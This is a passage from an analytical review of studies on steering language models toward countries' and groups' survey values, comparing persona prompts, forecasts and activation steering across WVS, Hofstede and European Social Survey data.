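The models also had to choose one option, so even their best possible answers would be some minimum distance from those of a divided population. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report this minimum. If it averaged 0.20, GPT-5.4's forecasts would have closed about half of the gap that could be closed, and its persona answers about a fifth. The framings would rank the same, since the minimum applies to all of them, but 21% would greatly understate how well the model could predict the population's answers.

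The wording of the forecasting prompt probably understates it too. Every prompt in the study, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to pick the option "that best matches your view" if it was unsure. A model that took this literally would give its own answer where its knowledge of the country was weakest. Claude may have done this more than the other models, but the data can't confirm it.

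### Religion moves most

The gains varied widely by subject. With the forecasting prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.187 closer to the population's on religion and science, compared with 0.111 on work and economic fairness and 0.076 on morality. Qwen's answers also moved 0.187 closer on religion and science and 0.090 closer on gender and inclusion, but they moved slightly away on democracy and governance (−0.014) and on trust and institutions (−0.022). GPT-5.4 and Gemini improved in all seven subject categories.

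Only ten of the 101 questions were about religion and science, but those ten account for roughly a quarter of GPT-5.4's total improvement and over half of Qwen's.

The largest gains came on questions about belief in God, the importance of God, freedom versus security, the environment versus economic growth, and worries about war or terrorism. The questions with the weakest results included those about confidence in institutions, the fairness of elections, and whether officials face consequences for corruption.

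Wedgwood and colleagues also scored the answers on ten themes, such as religiosity and institutional trust, and compared each model's position with the population's average on a scale from 0 to 1. On religiosity, forecasting brought GPT-5.4 closer by 0.384, Qwen by 0.360 and Gemini by 0.266. These gains are larger than those for the subject categories partly because a single answer can match an average exactly. Results on the other themes varied by model. On redistribution and state responsibility for welfare, GPT-5.4 moved 0.165 closer and Claude moved 0.037 away. Gemini stood out on prioritizing work and material security, where it moved 0.256 closer. So the models were not just giving more conservative answers to every question when a prompt named a country.

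The team's explanation is that models pick up "socially legible" differences, the kind that people writing about a country tend to mention. Travel guides and newspapers both describe Jordan as more religious than Sweden, but far fewer texts cover how much confidence Jordanians have in their courts. Two other causes may contribute. A model whose default answers are secular has more room to improve on religion. And confidence in a government can change when the government does, so text written over several decades is a poor guide to how people felt in the year of the survey.

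### Knowledge that a role leaves unused

One possible explanation for why a model predicts Jordanians' answers better than it answers as a Jordanian is that models have more information about a population than they use in role. A model's answers in role would then fall between its default answers and its predictions for that population. Abels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told Gemma 4 31B to answer as the average person from various countries. Its answers moved across the cultural map but consistently fell short of the countries' real positions. This result alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because a model that lacked information about how far Ghana's position on the map is from its own default would also fall short.

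Asking the same model in both ways gives better evidence. Meister and colleagues had five models write out the percentages for a group's answers and also generate a string of 30 answers for that group. The shares in the strings were less accurate than the written percentages for all five, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Part of this gap is due to chance, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

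*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the two tasks *emulation* and *estimation*. In emulation, a model answers as one respondent at a time and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, it states the percentages directly. The researchers compared the results on 59 Pew economics questions with the answers of Americans as a whole and of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, the models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options.

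They tested each model as a *base* version, trained only to continue text, and as the version its developers had then tuned to act as an assistant. The table shows total variation distance from the survey. Giving every option an equal share scores 0.271 on this measure.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
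| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo assistant stated the percentages quite well, but when it played the respondents it did much worse than giving each answer an equal share would have. This fits the idea that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. The base version complicates that explanation because, with a score of 0.274, it was not nearly as bad at playing respondents, so the problem seems to come from the assistant tuning rather than from role-play itself. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model never stops being the assistant, so researchers get an assistant imitating a Democrat. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that tuning just makes a model's output less varied.

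In role, the tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Exaggeration can occur when a model's answers vary too little within each group. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy, the real distance between them is 0.10, but a model that always gives each group's more common answer puts them at a distance of 1. So a role can pull answers toward the model's default, as Abels and colleagues saw with countries, or make groups seem more different than they are. In either case, the model may contain more accurate information about a group than its answers in role show.

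This comparison between estimation and emulation changes both the request and the form of the answer. Wedgwood and colleagues had the model choose one option in every condition, so for GPT-5.4 the request alone made a difference. They also tested much larger models than Grief-Albert and colleagues could test in pairs, because each pair needs a base version and leading companies do not release base versions of their best models.

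A few other studies point the same way with less force. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions that each expressed a value such as security or achievement. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 picked the action that fitted a named value 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as someone who held that value. Gemini's accuracy had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance, which is a strong name for a small effect. (They report drops of up to 10% on items the model had first got right, but selecting those items guarantees that the score can only fall.)

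*CLASH* (2025), a test of high-stakes dilemmas, found that models were easier to steer toward a given value when the question described someone else than when it put the model in that person's place. An exception was steering toward safety and away from self-esteem, where first-person wording worked better. The study attributes this to the emphasis on safety in the models' training. If that is right, first-person wording makes a model's answers reflect its trained leanings more, which helps only when those leanings match the target.

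Lutz and colleagues found no such advantage. They tested five open models on American survey questions and scored them by Wasserstein distance. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Think of a Hispanic woman" gave the same average distance across groups, 0.14, while an interview format gave 0.12. But both wordings were followed by the same question, "How would you answer", so even the third-person version did not ask for a prediction. The result suggests that changing the pronoun alone makes little difference, but it doesn't contradict the finding that asking for a prediction helps.

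### A forecast is not a position

On the other reading, forecasting is a different task, and doing it well is not evidence about the model's own values. A Finnish sociologist can predict Jordanian survey answers well without becoming more religious. Likewise, GPT-5.4's 21% measures how well it describes other people, and nobody would expect a correct forecast to change its advice on a divorce.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a persona prompt mostly does not change what a model holds to be true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some claims now known to be false. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score how strongly it represents a statement as true. With a persona prompt, the model identified itself as the character every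 time, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by those beliefs only 14% of the time.

The role did have some effect, since false claims the character would have believed scored higher than false claims the character would have rejected. The test also concerns facts. Whether the luminiferous aether exists has a correct answer, which a model can keep track of while saying otherwise, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for obedience in children. Still, the result makes it risky to say that a persona prompt gives a model a population's values. Forecasting and role-play may both draw on what the model knows about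 a group, and role-play may just do so less accurately.

Both readings can therefore be true. The model matches the survey less closely when it answers as a persona than when it forecasts the population's answers, because some of the information it learned goes unused. Forecasting is also a different task from answering as a persona, which limits what we can conclude from the forecast's success.

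### Simulating a survey and serving a user

For survey simulation, the relevant interpretation is that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. A researcher who wants to know how Jordanians would answer doesn't need the model's own position and should ask it for a forecast, preferably in percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6's forecasts were a distance of 0.142 from the survey results, about half the distance obtained by giving every answer an equal share. Anyone who needs the respondents' own words, as in a simulated interview, can't use percentages and might do better with a base model.

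*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that did not. Models gave the correct local answer more often when the prompt named the culture, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities when the prompt didn't name it. But naming the culture also made the answers more stereotyped.

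For an assistant serving users in Jordan, however, the forecasting score is the wrong evidence. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) includes "reflecting cultural norms and values" in what makes AI locally relevant. A model could predict Jordanians' answers perfectly and still give every Jordanian user the advice it would give a Swede. The framing closest to ordinary use, "I am from Jordan", closed just 2% of GPT-5.4's gap. This is not clearly a failure, because the prompt asks for the model's view and only mentions where the user is from. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the answer should change.

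Requests for advice give a model more reason to adapt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a career that the user's parents oppose. Each ended with "What should I do?", and some versions added a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated the advice on a scale from collectivist to individualist. All three models gave less individualist advice when users said where they were from, including GPT-5.4, whose answers had barely moved toward the survey answers after the same kind of sentence.

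The scores are rough, since the two judging models' ratings agreed only moderately. Less individualist advice is also not necessarily closer to what people in that country would want. But the contrast suggests that a survey score for any of the three framings is a poor guide to how an assistant treats its users. A forecast also describes the population, and the person asking may disagree with most of it. If a Jordanian woman is deciding whether to leave her husband, an accurate forecast could help her anticipate how her relatives will react, but it does not tell the assistant what she values.

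## Which populations steering brings closer and which it pushes away

The same instruction can bring a model's answers closer to one population's and push them away from another's. Tao and colleagues' persona prompts reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's (2024) answers and those of 107 countries and territories, but the distance stayed the same or grew for 31 of them. The table shows Jordan and the five places where the distance grew most.

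| Country or territory | Distance, no country named | Distance, persona prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 | 91% |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | −64% |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | −361% |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | −451% |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | −976% |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | −1,115% |

Before the prompt mentioned Finland, the model's answers were already very close to Finland's on the cultural map, and this tiny starting gap inflates the percentage change. But mentioning Finland still moved the answers 2.23 units away.

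Newer models show a similar split. Wedgwood and colleagues' forecasting prompts worked best for Jordan with three of the four models tested (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high, while Britain, Canada and the United States ranked low for every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts moved GPT-5.4's answers 0.093 closer to Indians' answers, but only 0.025 closer to Americans', 0.018 to Canadians' and 0.010 to Britons'.

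Qwen's answers moved away from those of the United States by 0.012, Canada by 0.030 and Britain by 0.020. Naming the country changed Qwen's answers a good deal, but only about a quarter of them improved and about 40% got worse, often on trust, democracy and corruption. Translation can't explain the split between countries, because the Kenyan, British and American prompts were all in English.

### Room to improve

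Part of the pattern follows from how far the model starts from each population. A model that starts 0.20 from Finland can get at most 0.20 closer, and any move longer than 0.40 takes it further away, whatever the direction. It starts 4.10 from Jordan, so it can get up to 4.10 closer.

To see how much this explains, suppose that naming a country always left GPT-4o 1.57 away from it, its average distance after steering. Steering would then bring GPT-4o closer to every country that started more than 1.57 away and push it further from any that started nearer. It would end up 2.53 closer to Jordan and 1.37 further from Finland. The actual changes were in the same directions but considerably larger.

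Taiwan does not fit this pattern. GPT-4o's default position was 2.40 from Taiwan's, almost exactly the average distance for all countries, so steering should have brought the model 0.83 closer. Instead, it moved the model 1.54 farther away.

Luther and Brown's December 2025 test on Hofstede's survey is another check, because its eight models started at different distances from the same six countries. GPT-4 started furthest from the United States, at 195 points across the survey's six dimensions, and a persona prompt closed 42% of that gap. DeepSeek-V3.1 started closest, at 52 points, and the prompt increased its distance to 98.

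But a model's starting distance from a population's answers only limits how much steering can help, and doesn't determine whether it helps. Over all six countries together, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 started almost equally close, but persona prompts moved Llama 38% further away and GPT-4 6% closer.

### The pull toward four countries

Steering can bring a model's answers much closer to a population's and still leave a poor match. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026, *LLMs and Cultural Values*) put 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey to ten models in 11 languages. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have successors.

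To compare countries, they took the 23 WVS questions on which answers vary enough and correlated the models' answers with each country's averages. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over the ten models, with every prompt in English. Prompts that named no country asked for the perspective of "a human".

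| Target country | No country named | Persona prompt | Persona answers compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
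| United States | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Steering improved the match most for Egypt and least for Germany, much as in Wedgwood and colleagues' results. But even after steering, the models matched Egyptians far less well than they had matched Germans without steering. When the models were told to answer as an Indian, their answers correlated 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'.

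Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe this as a persistent bias toward the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and found it in every model, wherever its developer was based. A single set of default answers can produce this bias, because Dutch, German and American people answer these questions much alike, and Japanese people answer them almost as similarly.

The models mostly gave neutral answers, with progressive ones on a few topics, and still gave some of these answers when the prompt named a country. On abortion, the 11 countries' average survey answers varied more than twice as much, relative to their mean, as the answers the models gave when role-playing people from those countries.

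The persona prompt raised the correlation for all 11 countries, so none lost ground as Finland did. This may be because correlation doesn't penalize exaggeration. A model steered toward Dutch values could overstate the differences between average Dutch answers to different questions and still score very well. For example, if a country's averages on three questions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model answers 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1.

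### Overshooting

Caricature is a plausible explanation for the Finland result. If a model already answers much as Finns do, the word "Finland" may still shift its answers, so that they exaggerate Finnish views. Tao and colleagues' distances don't show which direction GPT-4o's answers moved, but Luther and Brown report scores on each dimension, which can be checked directly for exaggeration.

Summed over the eight models, their persona prompts closed 22% of the gap for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. Iran's gap grew by 4% and France's by 14%. (For individual models, their percentages divide by the distance after steering. DeepSeek-V3.1's reported improvement of 31% is a 24% share of the gap closed.)

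These figures depend on constants that Luther and Brown chose themselves, and other choices would change every distance. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, but Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that nobody has published the ones behind the human scores. Comparing the difference between two countries in the survey with the difference between a model's two personas avoids this problem, because the constants cancel. The table does this for Japan and the United States, using the human scores that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté list.

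| Japan's score minus the United States' | Survey | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | +14 | +74 | +22 |
| Individualism | −45 | −92 | −55 |
| Drive for achievement and success | +33 | −46 | +43 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +46 | +48 | +57 |
| Long-term orientation | +62 | +19 | +37 |
| Indulgence | −26 | −102 | −62 |

Overshooting is a serious problem for some models and a mild one for others. GPT-5 showed twice the real difference in individualism, about four times the real difference in indulgence and five times the real difference in power distance. It also got the direction of the difference in drive for achievement wrong. When the prompt named Japan, GPT-5's scores moved by 359 points in total but ended only three points closer to Japan's. DeepSeek-V3.1 got the direction right on all six dimensions and exaggerated much less. Its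 scores moved by 203 points and ended 154 points closer.

The error for France looks more like a wrong stereotype. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French, by 72 points on average. In Hofstede's data, the French accept unequal power much more than Americans do (68 against 40), yet six of the eight models lowered their power distance score when the prompt named France. Luther and Brown found that the models consistently gave democracies lower scores on this dimension, which is correct for many countries but not for France.

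GPT-4o probably moved in the wrong direction when steered toward Taiwan, so this loss probably isn't overshooting in the strict sense either. To end up 3.94 units beyond Taiwan in a straight line, it would have had to travel 6.34 units, and no country on the map is more than 4.10 units from its starting point. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026) tested eight models on eight countries with the same map and reports that getting closer to a country and moving in the right direction do not always go together.

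Some steered models shift too little instead, as Gemma 4 31B did in Abels and colleagues' test. The two findings are compatible if naming a country shifts a model's answers by about the same amount whichever country it is, which would be too little for Ghana and too much for Finland.

### Large contrasts and small ones

Wedgwood and colleagues have a related explanation. Jordanians differ from a model's default in several ways, being more religious and more traditional in their social attitudes, and a model with even a crude picture of Jordan will get most of this right. Matching British answers takes a few small adjustments, so a model with only a rough picture of Britain will change too much or change the wrong answers.

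GPT-5.4's forecasts fit this account. On religiosity, they placed the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it, as the survey does. On trust in institutions, they predicted far more trust among Indians than Indians report, missed the unusually high trust in China and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. They also overstated how egalitarian Canadians are about gender and understated how egalitarian Britons are.

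There is further evidence in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's results for Egypt. Their models, told to answer as an Arab person, gave answers that correlated 0.48 with Egyptians', 0.57 with Indians', 0.62 with Turks' and 0.67 with Iranians'. That is what one would expect from a general picture of a religious and conservative society. (Interviewers in Egypt did not ask four of the 23 questions, all about sexual morality, so the comparison between countries is rough.)

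The same account explains why the studies disagree about Iran. Steering brought answers considerably closer to Iranians' own in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's test but pushed them slightly further away in Luther and Brown's. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's persona prompts matched differences between countries best on casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion. Luther and Brown's 24 questions are about jobs, bosses, thrift and free time, and knowing that Iranians are devout is little help in predicting their answers.

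Models' answers are among the closest to Japan's on the WVS questions, but Japan was one of the two furthest countries by default in Luther and Brown's study, which used a different questionnaire. Japanese people resemble Germans and Americans on the WVS questions but score extremely high for achievement on the other questionnaire. Luther and Brown's models mostly failed to reproduce that score even when the prompt named Japan, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models matched human differences least well on achievement. Steering brought answers closer to those of China and India in all three studies of these questionnaires, but did little to bring them closer to those of the United States in two of the studies.

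### How much text there is about a country

Uneven training data is the most common explanation for poor matches. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by telling GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to answer as citizens of various countries, in 21 combinations of country and language. It used each language's share of the world's websites as a stand-in for the amount of training text. That share accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

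The error measure probably inflates this relationship, because it counts an answer as wrong if it misses the country's average by at least half of that average. If people average 8 on a ten-point scale, the model can miss by almost 4 without an error, but if they average 2, missing by 1 is an error. Societies that consider abortion or homosexuality unjustifiable have low averages on those questions, and many of them speak languages with few websites. The final results also exclude Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite its many speakers.

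Taken at face value, the result concerns how close a steered model ends up to a population, not how much steering helps. A shortage of training text could explain why the models' correlation is only 0.48 with Egypt but 0.92 with the Netherlands. It can't explain why steering helps so little for Britain and the United States, since the models were trained on more text about them than about almost any other country.

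The final match doesn't simply follow a model's language training either. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that Llama 3.1 matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil, even though Meta tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese.

How much a population gains from steering depends mostly on how far its answers are from the model's default answers and whether people often write about the difference. The populations that the model matches best after steering tend to be those it already matched well.

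### Models built for a region

If a lack of local text were the main obstacle, a model built for a region should do better with that region's population. Wedgwood and colleagues compared their four general models with three smaller regional ones: Jais-2-8B for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. The table shows how far each model's answers moved toward those of the local population. The Arabic column averages Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

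| Model and prompt | Arabic | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional model, persona | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Regional model, forecast | −0.022 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-235B, forecast | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 0.114 | 0.081 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forecast | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.108 |

None of the regional models beat a general model at forecasting. But YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 (by 0.012) and Qwen (by 0.006) when answering as a Russian, and Airavata did about as well as Claude on India.

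Besides the regional models' small size, the comparison is limited because the table measures how far each model moves from its own default. A Russian model whose default answers already matched Russians' answers would have little room to improve, and would score badly here for the same reason GPT-4o did in Finland. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report how closely the regional models matched Russians before steering, so their results are evidence of how well these models respond to steering, not of which model matches Russians best.

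In Luther and Brown's test, the Chinese origin of DeepSeek's models gave them no advantage in matching China's answers. By default, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were the furthest from China of the eight models tested. Persona prompts closed 40% of the gap for V3 and 30% for V3.1, but V3 still ended up furthest from China, while Claude Opus 4 ended up closest.

### Groups inside a country

Every result so far is for a country as a whole. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues studied demographic groups within the United States, using 1,489 questions from Pew surveys and nine models that are now long obsolete. They described a group to the model in three ways: as an answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to belong to the group.

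According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's summary, the unsteered models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers worst. Steering toward a group usually improved the match only modestly, and the differences between groups persisted. They also report that AlKhamissi and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2024 after giving four models detailed personas of Egyptians and Americans, including class, education and age. The personas helped most for under-represented people and made the match more even across social classes.

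The fullest recent study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), measures models' positions without steering. It compares ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. It scores each model against each person from 0 to 1, using the questions that every model answered.

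The models matched richer, more educated and less religious people better. The average match score was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, and 0.039 higher for people who lived comfortably on their income than for those who struggled most. The difference between women and men was only 0.010. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.090. Comparing extremes favours country over religion or income as an explanation, because the extremes are drawn from 30 countries but only a few religions or income levels.

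A fairer test compares how well each kind of information predicts a person's score. Country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation for most models, about as much as 15 personal traits combined. Country and traits together explained 28% to 43%, so each explains some variation that the other doesn't. Wightman and colleagues confirmed this by reweighting each country's respondents to have the same mix of traits, which left the differences between countries almost unchanged.

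How much country and traits each explain also depends on the questions. For six of the ten models, country explained much less than traits did on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much the respondent is like a person who seeks adventure.

In this study, a model can score high without sharing a population's values, because the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle.

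### What counts as the target

Because of these differences, steering toward a country can move a model's answers closer to some of its citizens and further from others, a contrast like the one between Jordan and Finland. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people are secular and rate the justifiability of divorce at 8 out of 10, while the other 40% are devout and rate it at 3, so the national average is 6. If a persona prompt moves a model's answer from its default of 8 to 6, the answer gets closer to the devout citizens' rating but further from the secular citizens' rating.

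| Target | Gap before | Gap after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Devout citizens | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| Secular citizens | 0 | 2 | Undefined, since the gap was zero |

Steering would appear completely successful in a study of the whole country, but would appear to ruin a perfect match in a study of the secular majority. Wightman and colleagues' results suggest that in Europe, steering would worsen the match for educated, well-off and less religious people, whom the models already match best. This is a prediction, because they did not steer the models.

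Studies can also test the match with a different population from the one they name, without drawing attention to the difference. Wedgwood and colleagues' "Canada" consists of Canadians interviewed in French, a minority of the country, so the poor result there is not evidence about the English-speaking majority. Kazemi and colleagues likewise scored answers to a Swahili prompt about Kenya against only those Kenyans who were interviewed in Swahili. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté told models to answer as an Arab person but compared their answers with those of Egyptians, so a better match with the Arab world as a whole could have lowered the models' scores.

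## Whether steering reaches the values behind a model's choices

Steering could bring a model's questionnaire answers closer to a population's without changing the model's choices or advice. For example, a model might match how people rate the importance of God in their lives but not their views on holidays at work, raising children or what a friend should do about a divorce. Researchers have looked for a deeper change by making models choose between concrete options, altering their internal activity, and training them on survey answers and then testing them on something else.

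### From survey questions to dilemmas

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) studied three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. Direct survey questions often failed to get a clear answer from them. Llama refused 10% of the questions when a short prompt named a country and 30% when the prompt was more detailed. Of Qwen's answers, 40% were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

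The team therefore turned the cultural map's ten questions into dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, based on a question about the importance of religion, the model has to support (option A) or oppose (option B) a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, which are set in families, workplaces or legal disputes. The team kept 600, using half to build the steering method and half to test it.

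Dang and colleagues read the model's choice from its logits for "A" and "B", the raw scores behind its token probabilities. If *z<sub>pos</sub>* belongs to the secular or self-expression option and *z<sub>neg</sub>* to the traditional or survival option, the model's score on the dilemma is

$$P = \frac{e^{z_{pos}}}{e^{z_{pos}} + e^{z_{neg}}}$$

If the logit is 2 for supporting the elective holidays and 1 for opposing them, *P* is 0.73. The team averages these scores and converts the average to the scale of the original survey question. On the ten-point question about God, where 10 means very important, an average of 0.73 becomes 3.4. Models can favour an option because of its position, so the team randomly assigns the two sides to A and B.

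The conversion treats the probability of a choice as the strength of a value, and these can differ a lot. For example, a mildly secular employee might vote for elective holidays every time and still rate God's importance at 5, but the conversion would give a model that chose the same way a score of 1. This may partly explain why all three models looked more secular and more self-expressive in the dilemmas than in the direct questions.

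The team gave both the survey and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam to check that the two measure the same thing. Survey answers were significantly related to dilemma choices for six of the ten questions. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority and 0.57 for homosexuality. Trust was also one of the six, but its correlation was −0.30, so respondents who said they trusted people tended to choose the less trusting option. There was no significant link for happiness, petitions or national pride.

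### Adding a direction to the model's activity

Dang and colleagues then steered the models from the inside. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. For every training dilemma, the team had the model read the situation once with the secular (or self-expression) option and once with the traditional (or survival) one. If *a<sup>+</sup>* and *a<sup>−</sup>* are the activations at layer *ℓ* for the two readings, the steering direction is their average difference over *n* dilemmas:

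$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a^{+}_{i,\ell} - a^{-}_{i,\ell})$$

When the model faces a new dilemma, the team adds this direction, multiplied by a strength *α*, to its activations *h*:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

If a layer had only two numbers, and they averaged (0.9, 0.2) for the secular options and (0.4, 0.5) for the traditional ones, the direction would be the difference, (0.5, −0.3). Steering with a strength of 0.2 would add (0.10, −0.06) to the layer's numbers. The team tried steering at each layer separately and kept the four in each model where it changed the choices most consistently. These were all near the middle of the network, such as layers 16 to 19 of Qwen's 36.

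The direction contains no country's data, so the team combined it with a prompt to steer a model toward one of four countries. The basic prompt describes the model only as a person born and living in the country. The detailed one gives the person a name and lists the country's typical answers to the ten survey questions. The table shows how far each model is from the country's survey position on the cultural map.

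| Model and steering | Denmark | India | Mexico | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 1.71 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 1.80 |
| Llama, detailed prompt | 1.68 | 2.20 | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Llama, detailed prompt and direction | 1.30 | 1.86 | 2.05 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, none | 2.08 | 3.59 | 3.81 | 2.97 |
| Qwen, detailed prompt | 2.03 | 2.40 | 3.48 | 2.87 |
| Qwen, detailed prompt and direction | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
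| Gemma, none | 2.14 | 3.66 | 3.90 | 3.05 |
| Gemma, detailed prompt | 1.19 | 2.55 | 3.02 | 1.18 |
| Gemma, detailed prompt and direction | 1.63 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

Averaged over the four countries, the combination closed 84% of Qwen's gap, 56% of Gemma's and 26% of Llama's, compared with 13%, 38% and 5% for the detailed prompt alone. Neither prompt brought Llama significantly closer to any country, and the basic prompt moved it slightly away from India, Mexico and Vietnam. For Denmark and Vietnam, though, adding the direction left Gemma further away than the detailed prompt alone had.

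An 84% share is far above anything that prompts achieved in the studies of larger models, but the method uses the country's real survey answers. For each model and country, the team tried strengths from 0 to 0.6 and kept the one that brought the model closest to that country's real coordinates. The detailed prompt also contains the country's answers to the questions that define those coordinates. The test dilemmas were new, so the result shows that a setting found on one set of choices holds on another set about the same ten topics, but it shows very little about what the model knew about Vietnam.

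(The prompts also seem to contain a mistake. They describe the typical Dane as not very happy and the typical Mexican as not at all happy, which is so unlike what people in those countries usually report that the team may have read the happiness scale backwards.)

It is also unclear what the direction represents. By the formula, a positive strength should push a model toward the secular and self-expression ends of the map. But at a strength of 0.2, the self-expression direction moved Llama toward survival values in all three settings. The strengths used in the combination were also all positive, yet they brought the models closer to India and Mexico, which are closer to the traditional and survival ends than the models were at the start. Gemma needed to become more self-expressive to match Denmark, but the direction pushed it the wrong way. Negative strengths reversed the shifts, so the direction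 has a systematic effect, but its label may not describe that effect.

Steering lowered general accuracy. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the combination reduced Llama's score from 58.5% to 57.5%, Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 53.6%. The detailed prompt alone reduced Gemma's score to 56.2%, accounting for over half of its loss.

### When one axis moves the other

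Someone who wants a model to be more religious may not want it to be less trusting as well. Dang and colleagues measured this kind of side effect with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\text{movement along the other axis}|}{|\text{movement along the intended axis}|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended axis moved. With the direction alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the detailed prompt reduced it to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. Steering with either axis's direction also moved the models along nearly the same path across the map.

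The team points out that the axes are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. On this reading, the entanglement in the model reflects a real relationship in human societies, which a model that kept the axes fully independent would miss.

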